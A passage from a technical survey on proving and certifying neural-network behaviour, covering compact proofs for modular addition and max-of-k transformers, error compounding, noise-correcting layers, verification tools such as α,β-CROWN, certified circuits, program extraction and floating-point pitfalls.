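| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Predicting an output of zero for every input would give a relative error of 1, so the bounds are informative. But they are more than ten times the true errors.

The bound overestimates the error partly because the proof adds up errors that nearly cancel. Where the curve is rising, a centred rectangle is too high on the left of its phase and too low on the right, and the bound counts both errors. It also assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere.

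The uneven spacing of the neurons matters even more. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is almost as irregular as random placement. As a result, many rectangles lie some distance from their phases when laid side by side. Before folding and phase errors are included, the error bound is 0.59, whereas about 116 evenly spaced rectangles of equal width would give 2π²/116 = 0.17. In the real network, a crowded stretch of the circle partly compensates for a sparse one next to it, but Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to calculate how much.

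The result also depends on setting aside the linear half of the ReLU. Applying the method to the whole ReLU halved the average size of the integral to 0.42. The lowest total bound for frequency 12 was 0.55, which is vacuous because it exceeds that average. The lowest bounds for the other three frequencies were between 0.34 and 0.40, only just informative.

A relative error below 1 limits how far the layer's output can be from the formula, but it doesn't prove that the network gets even one sum right. That would require comparing the error with the correct logit's margin over the closest wrong answer. Suppose the four circles are equally strong and a = b, and scale the logits so that each circle adds 1 to the correct one. The idealised margin is then about 2.1. The proved error limits add up to about 1.4, and errors that large could reduce the margin by 2.8, whereas the true errors could reduce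 it by only about 0.2. The bound also omits biases and the connections that bypass the MLP layer. Yip and colleagues leave a complete bound on the logits to future work.

They repeated the analysis with other random starting points, for 151 networks in all. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Those 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the true errors were below 0.1 for 295 of them. For these 295, the median bound was 47% of the average size of the integral, and 99% of the bounds were informative. The explanation therefore holds for many networks, but the figures for the bounds exclude the 51 networks and 63 circles that fitted it less well.

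### The missing frequencies

The integral predicts logits that follow the pizza formula, but that formula fit the main network's actual logits with an R² of only 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the clock formula. This is odd because the network can't run the clock algorithm. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the |x| half of the ReLU, the R² was 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock formula. The integral was right about that half, so the discrepancy had to come from the linear half, which the integral had set to zero.

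The explanation had treated each neuron as having a single frequency. Most neurons also have a weaker secondary frequency, and in about 84% of them, across the networks with matching frequencies, it is double the main one. Its phase is roughly twice the main phase plus half a turn. The linear half of the ReLU passes this signal on, and summing over the neurons gives a multiple of −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)). Each circle's contribution is then

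[C · |cos(k(a − b)/2)| − D · cos(k(a − b))] · cos(k(a + b − c))

with C and D positive. When a and b are nearly opposite, the first term in the brackets almost disappears, but cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the second term adds about D. With the made-up values C = 4 and D = 1, the brackets range from 1 to 3, whereas the first term alone would range from 0 to 4. The logits depend less on a − b, which makes them look more like clock logits and protects the network where the pizza algorithm is weakest.

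Zhong and colleagues had already found circles with doubled frequencies that contribute a term of the same form. They considered these circles unimportant to the final predictions because their network was still 99.7% accurate without them. However, these secondary frequencies change the logits considerably.

The error bound did not reveal the secondary frequencies either, because it uses only the main frequencies and the |x| half of the ReLU. Comparing the formula with the complete logits exposed the gap.

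### Other MLP layers

In principle, the method could work for any layer whose neurons can be arranged along a line so that neighbouring neurons respond almost identically to every input. The sum over neurons then approximates an integral. Someone still has to find the arrangement and solve the integral, which Yip and colleagues describe as highly labour-intensive.

Later work on modular addition supports much of the mechanism. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks to add modulo 23 and found the same doubled, evenly spread phases. Replacing the ReLU with |x| or x² after training did not reduce accuracy, while replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, no better than guessing. They also derive an exact formula for the logits, including the margin, but only for an idealised network that squares its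 inputs and has perfectly balanced phases. A proof about a trained ReLU network would still need to bound its distance from this idealised network.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU layer with cosine weights and random phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof applies the margin rule to each logit's distance from its expected value. In a small experiment in the forum post *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs*, 256 random neurons gave over 95% accuracy and 512 gave 100%. The phases therefore don't need to be evenly spaced when there are enough neurons. These results are for weights that were chosen or randomly drawn, not trained.

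In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found that ReLU networks trained on modular addition learned input weights close to square waves, which switch between two values, rather than cosines. The cosine integral does not apply to these weights without changes.

No known formula plays the role of the integral for a language model's layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* bounds the error in an MLP layer more crudely. At each neuron, it keeps only the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and counts everything else as error. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error at each neuron is at most the total size of the omitted contributions.

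In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplies only about 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, which leaves a large error. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on all the other contributions. This raised the largest feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, up from 10% without the penalty. The language model did not change, so the improvement came entirely from choosing an explanation with a smaller error term, but the bound for the whole model is still vacuous.

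## Why do small errors add up to useless bounds?

In the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. A single pattern accounts for nearly all of the table. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the four matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

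### Six bounds on the same error

In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the two strongest patterns from each outer matrix and the strongest one from each inner matrix. The score table then splits into 35 simple products, which a program can calculate quickly, and an error term, which is the product of the four leftover matrices.

The proof needs to know how far apart two entries in the same row can be. The true maximum is just under 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 typically raises its score by about 7, so the error is about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring numbers. The proof can limit this maximum in several ways:

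| What the proof calculates | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Every entry of the full product | 1.85 |
| Product of three leftovers, with the row-difference inequality for the fourth | 7.94 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular value of each leftover | 43 |
| Row-difference inequality, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Frobenius norm of each leftover | 2,732 |

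A matrix's largest singular value is the most by which it can stretch a vector. For the four leftovers, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. The product could stretch a vector that much only if the direction each matrix stretches most came out as the direction the next one stretches most. In fact these directions don't line up, and the product stretches vectors by at most 7.6. (Multiplying by √2 converts a stretch into a difference between two entries.)

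The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is quicker to calculate but can be much larger than the largest singular value. The resulting bound of 2,732 is about six times the whole difference in score between 0 and 63, so it rules out almost nothing.

Only the last two methods take work proportional to the number of weights. Using the better of them cut the average guaranteed accuracy from 61.0% to 28.3% in the most compressed of the max-of-four proofs.

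### From four factors to forty

The same thing happens in any product of approximated matrices. Write each factor as A + E, where A is the idealised matrix and E its error. For two factors,

(A₁ + E₁)(A₂ + E₂) = A₁A₂ + E₁A₂ + A₁E₂ + E₁E₂

and everything after A₁A₂ is error. With n factors there are 2ⁿ − 1 error terms. If no A stretches a vector by more than a, and no E by more than ε, a term containing j errors stretches it by at most aⁿ⁻ʲεʲ. Adding up all the terms gives

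total error ≤ (a + ε)ⁿ − aⁿ

With a = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.22 for 4 factors and 6.0 for 40. Terms with a single error contribute only 2.0 of the 6.0, and the rest comes from terms with two or more errors. The sizes alone can't give a lower limit, because some matrices reach this one. If every A leaves vectors unchanged and every E adds 5% in the same direction, the error after 40 factors is 6.0.

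Now let each error be 0.05 times a random rotation, chosen independently of the others, and let each A preserve lengths. The errors are as large as before, but they point in unrelated directions. On average, the products of different error terms cancel, so their squared lengths add:

typical error = √((1 + ε²)ⁿ − 1) ≈ ε√n

This gives 0.10 after 4 factors and 0.32 after 40, about a nineteenth of the worst case. This holds only if the errors are independent and average zero. If each error also had a consistent part of 0.01, that part alone would add up to 0.49 after 40 factors. A trained network's weights are fixed numbers, so we can't simply assume in a proof that they behave like independent random draws.

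Shrinking the vectors doesn't help either. If each factor multiplies them by 0.9, the worst-case error after 40 factors falls to 0.11, but the signal falls to 0.015. To reduce noise relative to the signal, a network needs a nonlinear function.

### Errors without a known pattern

Gross and colleagues found that the leftover matrices look like noise, with no simple pattern that a proof could use. They call such errors structureless. Some tables of numbers have no short description. Of all strings with a given number of bits, fewer than 1 in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings.

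A proof only has to show that the errors stay small, not describe them fully, but even showing this can take a lot of work. Gross gave Filan the example of random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other. Confirming this for 10,000 particular vectors means comparing about 50 million pairs. According to Gross, a much faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the vectors came from a rule that guarantees they are nearly perpendicular.

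Gross also compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A complete proof would have to describe how growth works and then rule out every poison that could stop it, including ones lethal in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers usually study the mechanism that produces a behaviour and spend little time showing that nothing else in the network disrupts it.

Some noise does nothing useful on any input, and further training might remove it, but other noise is a side effect of circuits that matter on different inputs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such side effects in tiny networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature has its own direction, but the directions have to overlap slightly. Some apparent connections between features therefore reflect only the overlap,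 and Olah and colleagues call these interference weights.

Olah and colleagues trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated example with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. Testing each connection is impractical in a large model, since even ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. They suspect that this is the main obstacle to analysing whole models, though they describe their results as very preliminary.

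Interference sometimes has structure. In simple networks trained for longer, some features settled into regular pentagons. Very rare features formed no clean geometry, but the interference weights never exceeded a certain size. A proof could use such a limit if checking it took little compute.

### Layers that remove noise

Deep networks work, so their errors can't usually compound as badly as the worst case allows. One possible reason is that some layers clean up noise. If a feature should be either 0 or 1, a layer can apply

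f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

which returns 0 for anything below 0.25 and 1 for anything above 0.75. Inputs of 0.05 and 0.95 come out as exactly 0 and 1. Between 0.25 and 0.75, however, the function doubles differences. A proof that tracks only the largest possible magnification, as the crosscoder proof does, would therefore double the error at every such layer. After ten layers, it would have turned an error of 0.05 into 51, although the real error disappears at the first layer.

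This function uses two neurons per feature, but a network in superposition has fewer neurons than features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a network can still clean up noise, as long as few features are active at once. The paper's networks compute logical operations, such as whether both features in a pair are active (the AND of the pair). Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a pair gives the AND, plus a small error from other active features.

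Stacking such layers could make the error grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each one. The correction divides the error by a large factor. In a network D neurons wide, it works for up to about D^1.5 features, provided that the error in reading each feature is no more than about 1/√D. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a width of 10,000 would allow a million features with errors of up to about 0.01. The complete network can emulate a logical circuit with very many layers on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that activate few enough features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) traces the D^1.5 scale to how much error the correction provably tolerates. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a different construction that eliminates the accumulated error and so works at any depth.

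Such calculations are easy to get wrong. The forum post *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects an earlier version in which the errors turned out to blow up over several layers. Its construction packs T small circuits, each d neurons wide, into a network D neurons wide, with at most z circuits active at a time. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. If every ReLU let this noise through, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. With 2,000 circuits of width 10 in a network of width 10,000, the error would grow by a factor of about 1.4 per layer, or 32 over ten layers.

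The corrected construction assumes that small disturbances don't switch on the neurons of inactive circuits, so most of the noise goes no further. The post then estimates the errors, leaving out constant factors, as

average case: √(z · Td²/D²)

worst case: √(z² · log T · Td²/D²)

With five circuits active in the same example, these are about 0.1 and 0.6. Even the worst case can stay below a signal of size 1, but only because the calculation accounts for which neurons are off.

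Researchers chose the weights in all these constructions. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights almost certainly contains the AND of every pair of features, which can be read out with small error because many unrelated contributions average out. But this result covers nearly all random layers, so a proof about one particular layer must still show that the layer isn't an exception. Gross and colleagues cite this work when they speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors fail to compound.

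There is some evidence that language models remove noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in an early layer of six models and measured the effect near the end. Small rotations had little effect. If the models preserve features while suppressing noise, they should respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push split between two. The researchers fitted the pushes that just produced a given response to

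(x/a)ᵖ + (y/b)ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the pushes along the two directions, and a and b are the pushes needed along each direction alone. A model that responds only to the overall size of a push has p = 2, while p above 2 means that a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect. For directions found by contrasting prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3. For random directions it was about 2.

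The difference is consistent with noise removal, but it is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture (a = b) has to be only about 5% larger. The models' true features are also unknown, so these directions are only candidates. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) finds that a small trained network learned codes resembling those of Hänni and colleagues, but leaves open whether deeper networks learn correction layers.

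### Multiplying out, or changing the network

The simplest way to keep a proof's bound useful is to multiply the matrices out when the computation is feasible. This takes about 260,000 multiplications for the four attention matrices. Gross told Filan that this approach would be manageable even in a large language model, where the vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens. But it works only where no ReLU or other nonlinear function comes between the matrices.

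Another option is to find more structure in the error. In the attention example, removing the two strongest patterns from all four matrices lowers the limit from 7.94 to 5.67, because the remaining differences between numbers are small along every dimension of the network's running total. Gross and colleagues could not find a similar fact about how the first three matrices combine, so they still had to multiply them out.

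Developers could also add structure to the network. Gross described projects that use fine-tuning to suppress useless noise, and suggested rearranging networks so that whatever works by chance would follow a rule instead. The resulting proof would apply only to the altered network.

### Proofs about typical inputs

A proof can also cover only a "typical set" of inputs and bound the probability that an input falls outside it. Suppose a network reads 100 fair coin tosses and works only if between 35 and 65 are heads. About 0.18% of sequences fall outside that range, so proving that the network is right on all the others guarantees an accuracy of at least 99.82%.

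Networks that pick the largest number may also fail on unusual inputs, such as a sequence of nineteen 62s and one 63. If the 63 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 62, as in the max-of-four networks, the 62s together still get 5.6 times as much as the 63, and the network may answer 62. A random sequence is extremely unlikely to look like this.

To bound the probability of such failures, let wᵢ and vᵢ be, as in the cubic proof, the unscaled attention to the number in position i and the amount by which that number favours a particular wrong answer, now including the effect of the direct path. The wrong answer wins if S = Σwᵢvᵢ is above zero. Once the proof fixes the last number, the largest number and the positions where the largest appears, the other numbers are independent. For any positive λ,

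P(S > 0) ≤ E[exp(λS)] = E[exp(λw₁v₁)] × E[exp(λw₂v₂)] × …

where E is the average over random sequences. The inequality holds because exp(λS) is never negative and is above 1 whenever S is above zero. The equality holds because the numbers are independent. This is a Chernoff bound. Each factor is an average over at most 64 values, so the proof never has to list whole sequences. A computer can search for the λ that gives the lowest limit, and a poor choice makes the limit looser but never false.

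Suppose the largest number contributes −20 to S, and each of 19 other numbers independently has a 10% chance of contributing +3 and otherwise contributes nothing. In the worst case, S is 57 − 20 = 37, so a proof that considers only the worst case can't rule out a positive S. But S is positive only if at least seven of the 19 numbers contribute +3. The Chernoff bound limits the probability of this to 1.3%, and the true probability is about 0.17%.

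The proof then adds up the limits for all the wrong answers. This is always valid, but the total can be loose when failures tend to happen together. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the width needed for a layer that computes the AND of every pair of m features stored along random directions, with k of them active. When k is very small compared with m, a width of about 2k log m is enough for every output to be right with high probability, but making the expected number of errors vanish takes about 4k log m. The pairs share features, so one unlucky draw can cause many errors at once, which raises the average count even though most draws have no errors.

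The typical-set method needs a known distribution of inputs. The number task has one, because the researchers chose it, but nobody can write down the distribution of text that a language model will meet. An adversary could also pick atypical inputs on purpose. And the method deals only with randomness in the inputs. The proof still has to calculate the values of w and v from the weights, so structureless error in the weights remains. (Estimates that assume independence within the network itself are a different approach, and they give up the proof.)

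### Missing understanding, or a limit on short proofs?

Some worst-case bounds are useless only because the proof leaves out facts about the network. In the attention example, the bound is 2,732 because it allows for combinations that the four matrices never produce. Multiplying those matrices together proves the true worst case, which is 1.85. The bound that doubles at every cleaning layer becomes exact once the proof shows that the inputs stay near 0 or 1.

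That knowledge must also take little computation to check. Gross told Filan that even the max-of-four networks may depend on subtle "coincidences of random numbers" to keep their noise from growing. If an error is small only because thousands of unrelated numbers happen to cancel, the shortest proof may be almost as long as the full calculation, however well researchers understand the network.

Nobody has established how much of the error in trained networks is of this kind. Failing to find a pattern doesn't prove there is none, and the pentagons in the toy networks became visible only after longer training. Gross had not found any fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger models, but expected useful proofs only for models that developers had altered for easier analysis. For models as companies now deploy them, Gross expected any proof much shorter than running the model on every input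 to give a vacuous bound.

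## Can software certify a circuit automatically?

Researchers designed nearly all the proofs described so far by hand, one task at a time. Neural-network verification tools are general-purpose programs that can prove some properties of a network without an explanation of how it works. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, such as "the answer is 'stop sign'". The tool proves that the property holds throughout the region, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

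### How the tools work

Take a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

u = ReLU(x)
v = ReLU(2x − 1)
margin = 0.25 + u − v

Suppose the tool has to prove that the margin is always positive. The simplest method passes the region through the layers as intervals. Here u lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, v also lies between 0 and 1. This only shows that the margin is at least 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75, which is too low to prove that it is positive. The bound is loose because the intervals ignore that both neurons receive the same x. In fact, v reaches 1 only when x = 1, and then u is also 1.

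Linear bounds keep some of this information by limiting each neuron with a straight line in x. In this region u is at least x/2 and v is at most (x + 1)/2, so

margin ≥ 0.25 + x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25

This is closer, but still negative. The tool now splits the region at x = 0, where u switches on:

- For x between −1 and 0, both neurons are zero and the margin is 0.25.
- For x between 0 and 1, u is exactly x. Because 2x − 1 now lies between −1 and 1, a tighter line holds for v, which is at most x. The margin is again at least 0.25.

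The two cases together prove the property. If the constant were −0.1 instead of 0.25, the tool could return x = 1 as a counterexample.

This method is called branch and bound. In a ReLU network it always reaches an answer eventually, because the network is linear once the tool has fixed which neurons are above zero. But n undecided neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. The problem is NP-complete (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*), and every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. The tools are practical only when the linear bounds settle most cases early.

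Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time carried no penalty. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It accepts transformers as well as image networks, but size remains the obstacle. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that certified circuits and compact proofs still work only on small models.

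### Three guarantees for a circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to find circuits that provably agree with the network. Let M(x) be the network's output and C(x; a) the circuit's output when the removed parts have activations a. The first two guarantees are:

agreement over inputs: |C(z; 0) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of a given input

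agreement over replacements: |C(x; a) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every a that the network produces on some input within ε of x

The first fixes the removed parts at zero (any other constant would do) and varies the input. The second fixes the input and varies the removed parts over the values that nearby inputs can produce, which makes it a restricted form of pessimal ablation.

Verification tools normally check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into one network with two branches. To check agreement over inputs, both branches receive the same input, and the tool bounds the difference between their outputs. To check agreement over replacements, one branch receives a nearby input and passes the activations of the removed parts to the other branch.

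The third guarantee is minimality, which has four versions. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network that XORs the outputs of six parts. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0, so the network's output is always x₂.

| Version | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
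| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | x₁, x₁ XOR x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | x₂ |

The locally minimal circuit contains two copies of x₁ that cancel. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

The main algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its parts from output to input, removing a part whenever the tool can certify that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. Each pass takes one query per part. Repeating the passes until no more parts can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of queries can grow with the square of the number of parts. A binary search needs a logarithmic number of queries but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

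A single pass can keep parts the circuit doesn't need. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. The last term is enough on its own, but removing either ReLU alone changes the output, so the algorithm keeps everything. This happens because adding a part to a working circuit can break it. The agreement test is called monotonic if adding parts never breaks a working circuit, and Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass with a monotonic test gives a subset-minimal circuit.

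The test is provably monotonic under three conditions. The circuit must satisfy both kinds of agreement at once, the region for replacements must include the region for inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the replacement region must be one that a single input in that region can produce. A trained network may not meet the last condition, because its later activations depend on its earlier ones. The proof of minimality is therefore less secure in practice than the two proofs of agreement, which don't rely on that condition.

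If the test is monotonic, software can also find the smallest working circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal makes the network stop agreeing with the original, so every working circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. If the blocking sets are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}, the smallest working circuit is {A, C}. When only some of the blocking sets are known, the smallest selection with a part from each of them gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. If that selection also passes the agreement test, no smaller circuit exists.

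### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The circuits were made up of neurons in the digit network and, in the others, of convolutional filters, which scan an image for a local pattern. Each circuit had to work for three images, all from the same class if the network was a classifier. The comparison method used the same search but tested agreement only on the three images themselves. The table gives averages for agreement over inputs.

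| Network | Parts | ε | δ | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

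ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The sampled search took less than a second. Its circuits usually failed somewhere in the region, but adding one to three parts was typically enough to certify them. The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage, because the sampled search never tested nearby images. Searching for bad examples around each image might have closed some of the gap with much less computation.

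The certificates also cover little. For the classifiers, δ limits only the error in the correct class's logit, so a certified circuit may still give a different answer from the network. Requiring every logit in the digit network to stay within 4 of its original value raised the average circuit size to 28.1 of the 34 neurons. Widening the region to ε = 0.05 had a similar effect, with certified circuits averaging 28.8 neurons and taking 28 minutes. None of the sampled circuits agreed with the network throughout that region.

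Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed the test for agreement over replacements. The certified circuits were about the same size, and in the digit network they were smaller (17.0 neurons, against 20.0 with zero ablation). Their small size is not very surprising, because if ε is very small, the replacements are nearly identical to the original activations and even an empty circuit would pass. The CIFAR-10 circuits, by contrast, kept 65.6 of 72 filters and took 90 minutes each. The tool ran out of time when checking 31% of the zero- and mean-ablation circuits for that network, and the pass rates above exclude those cases.

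The minimality test used 50 images of single digits. Checking every group of up to three neurons can take 6,579 queries per image. Some circuits from the single pass matched the lower limit on size, which proves they are as small as possible if the test is monotonic.

### A certified circuit in a language model

A certified circuit shows which parts are enough, but not what they compute. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, also checks a circuit against a short program that describes its behaviour. The model is the size of GPT-2 Small, and the task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark.

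Somani could not verify the original model, so the final version uses simpler attention and activation functions, has no normalisation layers, and replaces some attention heads with hand-restricted programs. In this version, a circuit with three connections matches the description on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. It also gives the same answer when every number in the final running total changes by up to 0.01. The complete check takes 67 seconds.

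The list of prompts is finite, so running the circuit on each one would also have confirmed its answers. The proof adds the guarantee about the infinitely many possible changes to the running total. On a similar task with brackets, no circuit matched exactly until it included all 144 attention heads. Somani describes the result as a proof about a constructed model, not the original one.

### Guarantees near given inputs and guarantees on average

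The certificates for image networks hold for every input within a region, but the regions are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region around one MNIST image lets each pixel change by at most 0.01 and fills about 1 part in 10¹³³² of the space of possible images. That fraction exaggerates the problem, because most of the space is meaningless noise. But moving a digit sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by far more than 0.01, which takes the image outside its region. Each circuit is also specific to its three images, so the certificates don't establish that the network uses one circuit for all sevens.

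The compact proofs for finding the largest of four numbers are global, so they cover all 16.8 million possible sequences, but they allow exceptions. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 sequences without a guarantee, and someone looking for a failure could choose from those. Such a proof also needs a known distribution of inputs and a rule for the correct answer, and no such rule exists for photographs. A local certificate needs neither, because it compares the circuit with the network.

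A local certificate is therefore more useful for guarding against small, deliberate changes to a known input, while a global bound is more useful when the tested inputs may have been unrepresentative. Neither rules out a rare failure far from every tested input.

### Turning a network into a program

Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code, for which verification methods are much more mature. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

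1. Train networks of different sizes to find a very small one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its outputs, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states (the values carried from one step to the next) into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the transitions between clusters, and write them as Python code.

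MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers or summing the last few items in a list. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The 62 tasks exclude any that the networks failed to learn.

Some failures came directly from approximation. In some networks, the hidden states nearly formed clean clusters, but noise put a few wrong entries in the transition table, so no short formula fitted it. Other networks stored information as continuous values, which MIPS could not represent.

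For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Michaud and colleagues translated the extracted program into Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. But the proof covers only the program, which lacks the network's error term because steps 2 and 3 rounded it away. To extend the proof to the network, someone would have to show that every hidden state in each cluster's region moves into the right region at the next step. A verification tool could check this for a single step, and the result would then hold for sequences of any length.

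Rounding can greatly reduce accuracy. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied transformers designed to be converted into Python after training. One partly trained network added numbers correctly 90.5% of the time, but the program extracted from it did so only 14.2% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also show why extracted code needs checking. One program counted how often each symbol appeared in a sequence and passed every sampled test. A verifier then found that it returned 6 for a sequence of seven 4s. It had counted correctly, but no training example had required the answer 7, so 7 was not among its possible outputs. A separate network of the same design was wrong on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on every possible input.

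Other successors extend extraction to more kinds of network. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a transformer that can also handle continuous values, and reported results comparable to MIPS on shared tasks. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote trained transformers in RASP, a small programming language modelled on transformer operations. When a small network could handle longer inputs than those it was trained on, they often recovered a simple program from it.

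### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Like the compact proofs, most of these proofs are about exact real numbers, not the floating-point numbers that computers use. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. It gives 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the subtraction is done before the 1 is added. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so even the same network on the same machine can give slightly different results.

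A verification tool's own rounding errors can make its proof wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes how to prevent this by rounding every bound in the pessimistic direction. This makes the proof valid for exact arithmetic, though users can turn off the rounding for speed.

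The other problem remains even if the proof is perfect, because the deployed network is a different function from the one in the proof. Szász and colleagues built networks whose answers change with the precision or order of the arithmetic. A sum like the one above can act as a switch, and later layers can amplify its output as much as an attacker wants. Such networks could mislead every verifier they tested.

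An ordinary trained network has no such switch, and a proof with some margin can usually tolerate the network's rounding errors if someone bounds them. Somani's proof, for example, uses exact fractions, and separate tests compare the exact circuit with the floating-point version. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, would make the deployed network easier to verify. Testing every input on the deployed system also avoids the gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic, but only if the inputs can be listed and the hardware computes the same result each time.

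## Can an estimate without a proof do better than a worst-case bound?

A proof has to allow for structureless errors combining in the worst possible way. In the example of 40 multiplied matrices, the worst case was about 19 times worse than the typical result. ARC wants to estimate the typical result instead. This estimate comes without a guarantee, but it should usually be much closer to the truth.

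For the transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) estimates the average probability the network assigns to the right answer. The analysis roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds did. The comparison is a little loose because Wu considered only sequences without repeated numbers and scored the network's probabilities rather than its answers.

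### Independent until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the reasoning behind such estimates. To estimate the average of a product XY without knowing how X and Y are related, multiply their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

This is only a default. If someone later finds a relation between X and Y, the estimate has to change.

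The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln x)². Summing this probability over every x below one million predicts about 6,250 pairs.

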